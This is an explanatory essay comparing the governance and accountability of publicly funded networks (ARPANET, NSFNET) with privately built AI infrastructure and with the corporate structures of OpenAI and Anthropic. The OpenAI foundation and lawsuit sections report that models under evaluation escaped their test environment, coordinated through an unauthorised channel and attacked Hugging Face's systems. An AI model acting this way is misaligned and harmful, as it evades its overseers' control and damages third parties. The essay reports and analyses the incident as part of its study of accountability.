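Published protocols could not answer that question, because the agencies under suspicion worked in secret. The NSA had been publicly funded since 1952, but according to the opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Activities*, none of its representatives had appeared before the Senate in a public hearing until 1975. No statute had established the agency or defined the limits of its work. Congress could have cut the NSA's budget in any of those years, but most members knew too little about its conduct to judge whether they should.

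### ARPANET's cost beside Abilene's

There is no agreed total for what ARPANET cost. *Seeding Networks* (Press, 1996) used a figure of $25 million from a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Vint Cerf, who designed TCP/IP with Kahn, later asked in an email exchange, *Amount of funding from ARPA?* (2009), whether that figure included annual operating costs. Press (2009) could not remember, and concluded that the study must have defined the investment narrowly. Cerf's estimate was higher, but it also covered ARPA's radio and satellite networks and its early work on the internet. Public funding had evidently not produced clear accounts, and ARPA's files had large gaps, especially for the years before 1967.

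ARPANET cost far less than Stargate's first campus, in Abilene. American consumer prices have risen about eightfold since the early 1970s, so the usual figure for ARPANET, $25 million, is roughly $200 million in today's money. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's cost at $31.2 billion, about 150 times as much. Even if ARPANET cost four times the usual figure, Abilene would still be almost 40 times as expensive.

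Two other public projects, SAGE and the Manhattan Project, came much closer to Abilene in cost. Press lists SAGE, a computer system for American air defence, at $8 billion. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs.

| Project | Cost at the time | Rough cost in 2026 dollars | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET | $25 million, narrowly defined | $200 million | Defense Department |
| SAGE | $8 billion | $90 billion | Defense Department |
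| Manhattan Project | about $2 billion | $35 billion | US Army |
| Stargate Abilene | $31.2 billion | $31 billion | Private companies and their lenders |

These costs cover different things. ARPANET mostly used leased telephone lines to link computers that laboratories already had, whereas Abilene's cost includes the buildings and the chips. ARPANET was also an experiment, so its managers could let people use it free of charge and see what happened, which the owners of a campus with billions of dollars of debt cannot do.

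The difference in size also limits the lessons that can be drawn from the public record. ARPA could leave ARPANET to a few managers because a failure would have cost little. Abilene cost about twenty times ARPA's entire annual budget in the early 1970s, adjusted for inflation. If the government were paying for it, Congress would probably want to vote on it by name, and its members would argue over which state should get it. ARPANET is therefore good evidence of what a small, expert public agency can achieve, but a poor guide to how a government would manage a $31 billion construction programme. SAGE at least shows that a government can pay for computing on that scale.

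### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost slightly more than Abilene in today's money, and almost nobody in Congress knew what it was for. The War Department hid the spending under vague budget headings such as "Expediting Production". In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in military spending, began asking about a huge, unexplained plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to stop, and Truman agreed. He learned the full story only after becoming president in April 1945.

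Officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944, when they needed help getting more money through without questions. Most members learned about the bomb when the public did, after the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Congress had kept formal control by voting for the money, but most members could not question or judge a project they did not know existed. Secrecy had a strong justification in a war against Germany, which had its own nuclear programme, but it also meant that Congress never debated whether to build the weapon.

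After the war, Congress wanted to supervise the atomic programme while keeping its work secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the programme under a civilian commission, which had to keep a joint committee of both houses "fully and currently informed". A few legislators therefore knew enough to ask questions in time, but everyone else had to rely on their judgement. The committee became a strong promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

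## How NSFNET passed to private companies

In 1979 the United States had 120 university computer science departments, but only 15 of ARPANET's 61 sites were at those universities, according to Kesan and Shah's *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (2001), a legal study of how the US government handed the internet to companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds research, first set up a small network for computer scientists. In 1985 it began NSFNET, a much larger project that became the internet's backbone, the high-capacity long-distance network that connects smaller ones. NSF closed NSFNET in 1995 and left private companies to run the backbone.

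### The agreement with Merit, IBM and MCI

NSF originally wanted a network that would let researchers use five supercomputer centres. Dennis Jennings, whom it hired to lead the project, chose a general-purpose design with three levels. Campus networks connected to regional networks, which connected to a backbone that NSF paid for. Jennings also required every network to use ARPANET's open protocols, TCP/IP.

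The first backbone was soon overloaded, and in 1987 NSF invited bids to replace it. It rejected three of the six proposals as technically inadequate. The other three were priced at $40 million, $25 million and $14 million, and NSF chose the cheapest, although it had not scored highest on technical merit. That bid came from Merit, a non-profit network run by Michigan's public universities, in partnership with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The price was low because IBM offered equipment and services worth $10 million, MCI cut $5 million from the price of its lines, and the state of Michigan gave $5 million. *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*, a history of the period, suggests that MCI accepted a short-term loss to learn a business that could fill its new fibre-optic cables.

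The parties signed a cooperative agreement, under which an agency and a recipient work together on a project. Such agreements are usually looser than the procurement contracts ARPA used, and this one did not mention commercial use of the network.

Technically the project went very well. Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, told a House subcommittee in March 1992 that monthly traffic had grown more than fiftyfold since August 1988, while the agency's five-year cost had only doubled, to $28 million (Habermann, Hood et al., *Management of NSF Network*, 1992). The public paid far more for the whole system. Kesan and Shah put the cost of the entire NSFNET programme at over $200 million, and say that states, public universities and other federal bodies probably spent more than $2 billion on networking alongside it.

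### The rule against commercial traffic

The law governing NSF let it support computing "primarily for research and education", so the agency barred other traffic from the backbone. The restriction depended on a message's purpose, not its sender. Lexis, a legal database company, could serve law students over NSFNET but not Apple's legal department. NSF had no practical way to distinguish permitted traffic from prohibited traffic and relied on users' honesty.

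Wolff read the rule generously. In 1988 NSF let MCI's commercial email service connect as an experiment, reasoning that researchers would benefit from being able to write to more people. The agency also encouraged the regional networks to find paying customers, whose fees would help cover the cost of serving universities.

Companies that feared breaking the rule needed another network, and entrepreneurs built several. In 1989 two founders of New York's regional network started Performance Systems International (PSI), which served 1,500 organisations by 1992. In 1991 PSI and two other providers, UUNET and CERFnet, formed the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX). Its members paid a fixed fee to exchange any amount of traffic with one another for any purpose.

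### The dispute over ANS

By then NSF's own contractors had entered the same business. In June 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI told Wolff that they were forming a non-profit company, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), to run the backbone as Merit's subcontractor. ANS would own a faster network and supply NSF with service on it. Wolff agreed in a letter dated 10 September 1990 that also allowed ANS to connect commercial users.

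The partners announced the new company that month, but neither they nor NSF announced the permission. In May 1991 ANS set up a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE, to sell commercial access. The terms came out in December 1991, when PSI's president, William Schrader, released two letters between ANS and NSF. "It's like taking a Federal park and giving it to K Mart," Schrader told John Markoff of The New York Times, whose article Goodfellow (2020) reposted in *Who Paid for the Internet?*

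ANS's alleged advantage came partly from treating one set of lines as two networks, NSFNET for research and education and ANSNet for any traffic. A business that bought its connection from ANS could exchange commercial traffic across the backbone with any regional network that had signed an agreement with ANS. PSI's customers could not, because NSF had given this permission only to ANS. A connection is worth more when it reaches more people, and the backbone reached over 600 colleges and universities. ANS also had a steady income from the government. According to Kesan and Shah, its only operating revenue at the start was $9.3 million from NSF.

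ANS wanted commercial users to pay at least the average cost of their connection, which could be much more than the cost of adding them. Suppose a network costs $1 million a year and has ten customers, and an eleventh would add $10,000. The average cost is then about $92,000, so an eleventh customer who pays it also lowers the others' bills. ANS also planned to count commercial traffic separately, charge more for it and put the extra revenue into a fund for the regional networks. It never put this version of its pricing into effect (Perlman 1995, *Pricing the Internet*).

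CIX asked ANS to interconnect in late 1991, but ANS refused CIX's standard terms, arguing that CIX's members wanted to use its network without paying their share of the investment. CIX replied that ANS was using its control of the backbone to make rivals either fund its scheme or lose their connection to the universities.

Both sides appeared before the House subcommittee in March 1992. Schrader said that NSF had privatised a federal resource in secret. He also objected to conflicts of interest. Douglas Van Houweling, for example, was chairman of ANS and sat on the board of Merit, which was supposed to supervise ANS. Mitchell Kapor, who chaired CIX, called the arrangements "well-intentioned" but said that they had tilted the market.

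Van Houweling replied that the government had transferred no assets to ANS, which owned its equipment and leased its lines. He added that Merit and its partners had spent more than four dollars for every dollar from NSF. Gordon Cook, a journalist, examined ANS's tax documents and disputed a more modest version of this claim. On the most generous reading of them, ANS had contributed 4% more than the government, and on a stricter one it had made a profit.

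The main complaint concerned the valuable permission NSF gave ANS to carry commercial traffic. Van Houweling's point about assets was accurate but did not address this. Kesan and Shah argue that NSF should have opened the permission to competitive bidding. There would probably have been bidders, since three groups had made technically acceptable offers for the backbone in 1987 and more than thirty firms commented on NSF's plans in 1992.

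But the permission was less useful than ANS had hoped. When the database company Dialog bought commercial service from ANS, it found that it could not reach most of the network, because most regional networks had refused to sign ANS's agreements. Perlman puts Dialog's reach at a quarter of the network, while Schrader told Congress that Dialog could reach fewer than 5% of internet users. ANS controlled the lines between the regional networks, but it needed those networks' cooperation to sell access to the universities.

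### What the reviews found, and the settlement

After the hearing, Congress asked NSF's inspector general to investigate. The report, released in March 1993, found that allowing commercial use was consistent with NSF's mission. But it also found that NSF had barely documented its reasons, had not submitted the decision to any review, and should have announced it. The investigators had to reconstruct NSF's reasoning from interviews two years later, and they wrote that these gaps reduced their confidence in the decision.

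Wolff's letter had set two conditions. Commercial users had to pay at least the full average cost of their connections, and ANS had to spend the money on improving the network, so that NSF's service did not suffer. In December 1993 Cook used freedom of information law to ask how NSF was enforcing these conditions. Cook was a persistent critic of the deal, but *Conditions of NSFnet privatization apparently not Enforced* (Cook, 1994) reported NSF's own replies. NSF measured the network's speed, but it had no documents from ANS showing that users were paying the full cost, and it had no record of its own showing how ANS had spent the money.

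In June 1992, three months after the hearing, ANS gave in and agreed to exchange traffic with CIX for a provisional period. Its subsidiary formally joined CIX in February 1994. Kesan and Shah say that ANS "greatly impeded competition" for almost four years. That seems too strong, because they count up to the date of formal membership even though traffic had been flowing since 1992. PSI was also profitable by the time of the hearing. Congress relaxed the rule on commercial traffic in October 1992, letting NSF support other uses of the network if they would make it more useful for research and education.

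### The 1995 shutdown

Few people opposed privatisation itself. Federal planners had assumed since 1987 that companies would eventually run the network, and both parties favoured deregulation. The open question was how to privatise the backbone without simply leaving it to ANS.

Wolff would have preferred to give the backbone money to the regional networks and let them buy service wherever they liked. The regional networks told NSF they weren't ready to manage this, and other federal agencies feared the plan would make the network unstable. NSF instead designed a system in which several commercial backbones would compete and meet at public exchanges called network access points. It published a draft in June 1992, received more than 200 pages of comments and issued the final version in May 1993. Kesan and Shah consider this process fair, open and clearly better than the ANS decision.

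In February 1994 NSF chose four companies to run the exchanges: Sprint for New York, Metropolitan Fiber Systems for Washington, Ameritech for Chicago and Pacific Bell for California. The regional networks moved to commercial providers over the following year, and NSF shut down its backbone on 30 April 1995. In August 1996 it announced that it would stop sponsoring the exchanges.

NSF adopted neither explicit performance standards for the exchanges nor rules on interconnection, although commenters had warned it about both gaps in the design. An official at NASA, which relied on the network, had asked for the standards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that Kapor also headed, had asked for the rules. Kapor had already suggested three ways to secure such rules: a condition in NSF's contracts, an order from the telecommunications regulator, or a binding agreement among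 the companies.

### What went wrong in the handovers

Kesan and Shah accept that privatisation was the right policy but say the government managed it badly. They blame secretive decisions, the favouring of existing contractors over competition, and a technical design that helped large networks at the expense of small ones.

A large network can demand payment from a small one because it loses less if they disconnect. If a network with a million users disconnects from one with ten thousand, its customers lose contact with ten thousand people, while the small network's customers lose contact with a million. In 1997 UUNET, which had helped found CIX as a challenger to ANS, announced that it would no longer exchange traffic for free with much smaller networks. By 2000 five companies controlled 80% of the American backbone.

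The public exchanges could have given small networks an alternative, but they became congested. Sprint's backbone ran at 2.5 billion bits per second, while the fastest connection at the exchange it managed ran at 45 million. The large companies linked their networks privately, so they had little reason to pay for improvements to the exchanges. By one estimate, the exchanges lost 10% to 40% of the data packets passing through them, though that estimate came from InterNAP, a company that sold ways to avoid the exchanges.

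Domain name registration was a more complete monopoly. Under an agreement with NSF, Network Solutions registered names ending in .com, and from 1995 it could charge for them. The company sold for $3.9 million that year, and its market value later reached $21 billion. Kesan and Shah attribute that growth to excessive fees, which the company could charge because the government had given it sole control. They also criticise ICANN, the private non-profit body that was taking over management of the domain name system, for making decisions without enough openness or public input.

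Their remedies follow from these failures:

- Agencies should make privatisation decisions openly, record their reasons and invite public comment.
- They should hold competitive bidding for valuable rights instead of giving them to a current contractor.
- Research agreements should state from the start who may use publicly funded property commercially.
- Backbone companies should have to connect with competitors on non-discriminatory terms.
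- ICANN should answer to the internet's users.

The diagnosis is more convincing for domain names than for the backbone. Kesan and Shah cite the economist Shane Greenstein, who takes the opposing view that NSF got the privatisation right, with some luck. They answer that Greenstein was looking at the thousands of companies selling internet access, which all depended on the five big backbones. But that group of five did not last. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, went bankrupt in 2002, and so did Genuity. Level 3 bought Genuity's network the following year. Kesan and Shah give Level 3 as an example of a newcomer that the big companies could keep out by refusing to interconnect.

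Competitors could lay new cables, and investors paid for many of them, but competitors could not create a second .com. Verisign bought Network Solutions in 2000 and still runs the central .com registry, although many companies now sell .com names to the public.

### Kim's argument about public origins

Eunji Emily Kim, a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, argues that the internet's public origins made it easier to govern than AI. The argument in Kim's *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (2026) has five premises:

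1. Governments developed the internet before private investors were sure it would pay. Public agencies therefore set the research agenda and defined the protocols.
2. Commercialisation in the 1990s left those foundations in place, so regulation, technical standards and government purchasing still worked as ways to influence the internet.
3. Private companies built the foundations of modern AI with their own capital. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index.
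4. A government that is absent from the foundations of a technology loses influence over it and knows less about where it is heading.
5. AI developers don't fully know this either, because they scale up their models and then see what the models can do. It is hard to steer something that has no settled direction.

Kim concludes that the gap in AI governance is structural, so a better set of regulatory tools would not close it by itself.

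The history of NSFNET supports the claim about protocols. NSF required TCP/IP, which helped create a market in compatible equipment. Wolff told Congress that a common type of network switch had cost $120,000 before NSFNET, and that a much faster one cost under $10,000 by the time he testified. Companies took over the network in 1995, but none of them owned the protocols or could charge rivals for using them.

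Open protocols are a weak lever for a government, however. TCP/IP lets two networks exchange data but doesn't oblige them to. UUNET used the same protocols as everyone else when it began to demand payment from smaller networks. NSF could have prevented this through the conditions on its funding, but it lost that power when it stopped paying. Only general law remained, such as the merger rules that American and European authorities used to stop WorldCom from buying Sprint in 2000. These rules do not depend on who first developed a technology, and they apply to AI companies too. The same is true of regulation and government purchasing, two of the three levers in Kim's second premise.

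The best evidence for Kim's view comes from domain names. The Commerce Department took over NSF's agreement with Network Solutions in 1998, and a version of it still limits the wholesale price that Verisign may charge for a .com name. The government has this special power because the system began as a public one and officials kept the agreement in force. The government gave up a similar power in 2016, when it ended its contract with ICANN for managing the central records of the domain name system.

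Public funding did not guarantee the knowledge that Kim's fourth premise associates with it. NSF was ANS's largest customer but did not know whether ANS was meeting its conditions. However, Cook could use freedom of information law to discover that NSF did not know, and an inspector general could investigate the agency's decision. Neither method would reveal the terms of a lease between Oracle and OpenAI.

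Kim's own proposal also weakens the claim that private origins are decisive. It is based on the regulation of genetically modified crops in the 1990s, when governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to prove safety, without trying to compete with biotechnology companies. Kim would set similar terms for AI in public services, critical infrastructure, employment and credit. If that worked, governments could control important uses of a technology they had not built. Kim acknowledges that this would be harder with AI. A regulator can test a crop for one purpose before it reaches the market, whereas people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model after its release.

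Kim understates how much timing mattered in the NSFNET case. NSF had the most power over the future backbone companies in 1993, when those companies wanted its contracts and the universities' business, but NSF asked for too little in return. Officials' bargaining power over Stargate's Ohio campus will likewise shrink as the campus is built.

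## Who can demand answers from a private builder

The freedom of information law that Gordon Cook used against NSF does not cover OpenAI, Oracle or SB Energy. Other bodies, from the companies' own directors to a county commission, can still question these companies, but each body asks about different things and can punish different failures.

### What accountability means

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as explaining one's conduct to a body that can question, judge and penalise it. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, calls that body a "forum". Explaining can mean handing over data on tasks, results or procedures. After a failure, it often means giving reasons too, as Bovens noted in *Public Accountability* (2005). Penalties only have to be possible, so a company that explains itself well and escapes punishment has still given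 an account.

Transparency is weaker than accountability because it only means that information is available. A company can publish a long safety report that nobody has the power to question. Responsibility means having a duty or having caused an outcome, and a company can be responsible for something without answering to anyone for it. Control is the power to direct what a company does, usually in advance, but the people who control a company may also be hard to hold to account.

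In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguished accountability as a virtue, a quality of well-behaved organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. The distinction matters here because AI companies have made many voluntary promises about safety. Even if a company keeps such a promise for years, there is no accountability mechanism unless someone outside the company can act when it breaks the promise.

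### What each body can find out and do

A private AI company in the United States may have to answer to seven kinds of body besides regulators, whose powers depend on particular statutes.

| Body | Information it can compel | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Any company record, and answers from executives | Dismissing executives, blocking projects |
| Shareholders | Financial reports; in Delaware, core board documents if they show a proper purpose | Electing directors if their shares carry votes, suing directors on the company's behalf, selling |
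| Lenders | Whatever the loan contract lists, usually accounts and construction progress | Withholding money, demanding early repayment, taking the property |
| Courts | Internal documents and sworn testimony, once someone brings a valid claim | Damages, orders to act or stop, penalties for contempt |
| Legislators | Documents and testimony, if a committee issues a subpoena | Contempt proceedings, new laws |
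| State attorneys general | Documents and testimony, through investigative subpoenas | Lawsuits, settlements with conditions |
| Local governments | Whatever they require from an applicant for a permit or tax relief | Refusing approval or attaching conditions |

Formally, the board is the strongest of these, because it can ask for anything and dismiss anyone. But it can't easily use a sanction that might destroy the company. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for a reversal, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who dismissed him lost their seats.

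Lenders are in a better position, since they can stop releasing funds while a campus is half built. But they mainly want to know whether the borrower can repay. The banks lending $18 billion for Project Jupiter have good reason to monitor construction and rent, but little reason to ask what OpenAI will train there. OpenAI also isn't their borrower, because several companies divide ownership of the site.

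Individual members of Congress can question a private builder but cannot force it to answer, as when Senator Warren, whose party was in the minority, sent questions to OpenAI in January 2026. Committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will chair them from January 2027 because they won back control of Congress in the midterm elections (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Even then, Congress will not have the regular opportunity to question a private builder that annual budgets give it with public agencies.

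### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2024 it proposed ending the non-profit's oversight of that business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 they allowed a revised version.

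OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, has a financial stake in the business and a separate means of controlling it. The stake was about 26% of the company and was worth $130 billion at the time (CalMatters, 2025). Including rights to further shares, it was worth about $167 billion by the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

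The foundation's control comes from Class N stock, which carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into this arrangement.

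The two states' conditions largely overlap. They appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
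- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a foundation board committee twice a year.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or any serious weakening of its Class N rights.

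California's attorney general receives explanations and can ask questions, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes about the memorandum. The attorney general has no veto, but the notice period gives the state three weeks to prepare a lawsuit, and the foundation must pay the fees of the state's experts. The memorandum also lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the terms should its structure hamper a stock market listing. OpenAI would need their agreement, because neither side can end the memorandum alone.

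Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since emerged in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a rival. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, quotes this testimony, which gave the public more information about the committee's work than OpenAI had.

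The same critics found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff to supervise the company. Its independence is also limited. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical assessment. Most of the foundation's directors are therefore reviewing their own decisions when they review those of the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the foundation's board in September 2026, which met the states' minimum of two directors who are not on the company's board.

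The arrangement had its hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain recounts that roughly 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI says the safety committee is overseeing the investigation, but it has not disclosed whether the committee knew of the earlier escapes.

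Delaware has since served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, as Baker reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). A body with legal authority is now asking questions, but it has not yet reached a judgement or imposed any consequences.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it was never a charity. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form was not enough, because it lets directors consider the public's interests without making them accountable to the public.

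Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would first elect one of five directors and eventually three. They can now elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public.

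The filing also disclosed a new source of control, a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the five share classes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
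| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly 10% of the company together, judging by Lichtenberg's figures. They have pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic warned investors in the filing that Class A holders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. There are two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree, their 50.1% is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and it lapses once fewer than three founders have remained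 at the company for 90 days.

The founders and the trust together choose every director. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their sanction is to replace directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees the trust as a good governance body rather than one specialised in AI safety.

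Someone also has to be able to check the trust. Before the filing, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. Mowshowitz reads the new terms as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. If that is right, people inside the company have final authority over the trust that supervises it. This protects Anthropic from investors who want faster profits, but it gives the public no new way to question the company.

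### Who can enforce the public purpose

In Delaware, a member of the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, but shareholders can if they together hold at least 2% of its shares. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

The difference is large for companies of this size. If 26% of OpenAI was worth $130 billion in October 2025, the whole company was worth $500 billion, and shareholders would have needed $10 billion of stock to bring such a case. Anthropic was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), but once it is listed, a holder of $2 million in shares can sue.

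A shareholder who sued would still find it hard to win. Delaware law treats directors as having balanced the competing interests properly if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if a sensible person could approve it. A shareholder could probably win if the directors ignored the public purpose altogether, but not if they considered it and gave it little weight.

The public has a better representative in OpenAI's case because its foundation is a non-profit. Delaware's attorney general acts for a non-profit's beneficiaries, which here means all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* quotes the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, are elected, so voters in those two states have some indirect influence over OpenAI, while people elsewhere depend on the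 two offices choosing to act.

### Local approval of data centres

Local governments deal with data centre companies before construction begins, when the companies still need permission to build and often want water or tax relief. Many companies first ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. They have ordinary commercial reasons for this, since competitors could learn their plans and landowners could raise prices. As a result, residents may not learn which company is coming until shortly before the vote or, as with OpenAI at Project Jupiter, until after it.

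State public-records laws let anyone request documents that a public body holds. A non-disclosure agreement generally can't override these laws, but the laws usually exempt trade secrets, and companies use that exemption. In 2021 The Oregonian newspaper asked The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, how much water Google's data centres there used. The city called the figure a trade secret and sued to avoid releasing it. The city gave up after 13 months, and the records showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water.

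These laws cover permits, tax agreements and water bills. They don't cover a contract between two companies unless one of them gives it to a public body. Doña Ana County has a draft of the lease for Project Jupiter's buildings because the companies wanted tax relief. If they had paid the full tax, the public would probably have had no lease to read.

A city council can refuse a developer's requests, as Tucson, Arizona, did with a data centre known as Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted the city to annex the 290-acre site and supply it with water. County officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, and in June 2025 the county approved the sale and rezoning of the land without naming the future user. In July the local news site Arizona Luminaria identified the user as Amazon's cloud division, citing a 2023 county memo. Hundreds of residents came to public meetings,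 many of them worried about the desert city's water, and on 6 August the council unanimously rejected annexation.

Beale switched to a cooling system that needed far less water and continued to pursue the project on the same site, outside the city limits. The council had succeeded on water use, the issue that worried many residents most, but it had no power over land outside the city.

Councils also lose most of their influence once they approve a project. They can enforce the conditions they set, but they can rarely add new ones when the company's plans change. Few councils have the expertise or legal authority to ask how a company tests the models it will train in the buildings.

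### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, the advocacy groups Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson reported.

The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an argument in four steps:

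1. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems without human direction, as in the attack on Hugging Face.
2. The companies' own leaders have warned of catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going very badly at about 25%.
3. The companies don't fully understand their models and have no reliable way to control them.
4. The risk will grow as the models become more capable, so a court must stop the companies.

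The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

A court can decide whether a practice broke the law, order a company to stop it, and make the company produce evidence. If the case survives the defendants' early attempts to have it dismissed, the groups could question executives under oath and demand internal records about the July attack, which could matter even if the groups lose.

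To sue under this law, though, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. Hugging Face might meet that test easily, but it is not a plaintiff, and the catastrophes that the groups fear most have not happened. The California Supreme Court did rule in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes count the resources it diverted to fighting a practice as such a loss, which gives advocacy groups another route. Even if the groups won, the law does not allow damages, so the court could not compensate anyone the models have harmed.

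A general freeze is the hardest order to win. The judge would have to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, although no legislature has set a limit. California courts also often refuse to use this law to settle complex economic policy. An order would bind only the defendants, not their competitors in China. Oracle, Crusoe and the other builders of Stargate are not defendants either, so they could keep building, though a freeze would give them much less reason to do so. The groups seem more likely to win documents, or a narrow order on a subject such as the testing of agents, than a general freeze.

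### When private accountability is stronger

The groups could at least bring this case in an ordinary court, against companies that cannot classify their records. Defenders of private funding can fairly say that some public programmes, such as the Manhattan Project and the NSA before 1975, escaped such scrutiny.

The Hugging Face attack supports their argument. The victim was another company, with no duty to keep OpenAI's secrets, and it reported the attack publicly and to the police before OpenAI had understood what happened. If a secret government laboratory had run the same test and attacked another agency, the public might not have heard of it for years. But companies also hide a lot through trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements, without a war to justify it. Private ownership doesn't rule out classification either, since OpenAI and other AI companies do defence work.

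Investors also ask for information that the public can use. To sell shares, Anthropic had to publish a filing that covers its finances, voting arrangements and main risks, and the law punishes companies that mislead investors. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to compute. ARPANET cost a tiny fraction of that, but it never had clear accounts. Investors mostly want to know about returns, though, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the dangers of AI in the filing. OpenAI had not listed its shares, so it did not have to publish comparable accounts.

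The advantage is clearest in compensation law. Federal agencies are immune from many lawsuits over policy decisions, but a private company acting on its own account has no such immunity. People who lived downwind of American nuclear tests in Nevada sued the government over their cancers, and in 1984 a judge ruled for ten of them. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 on grounds of immunity, and the victims had to wait until Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990.

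Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. A company with $100 billion of assets that caused $1 trillion of damage could compensate its victims for at most a tenth of their losses, and it would have no financial reason to guard against the rest. Insurance may not cover the difference. Anthropic warned in an amended version of its filing, which Irreplaceable Education Fund cites in the complaint, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Builders can also limit their losses by putting each part of a site into a separate company, as at Project Jupiter, leaving anyone harmed there with fewer assets to claim against.

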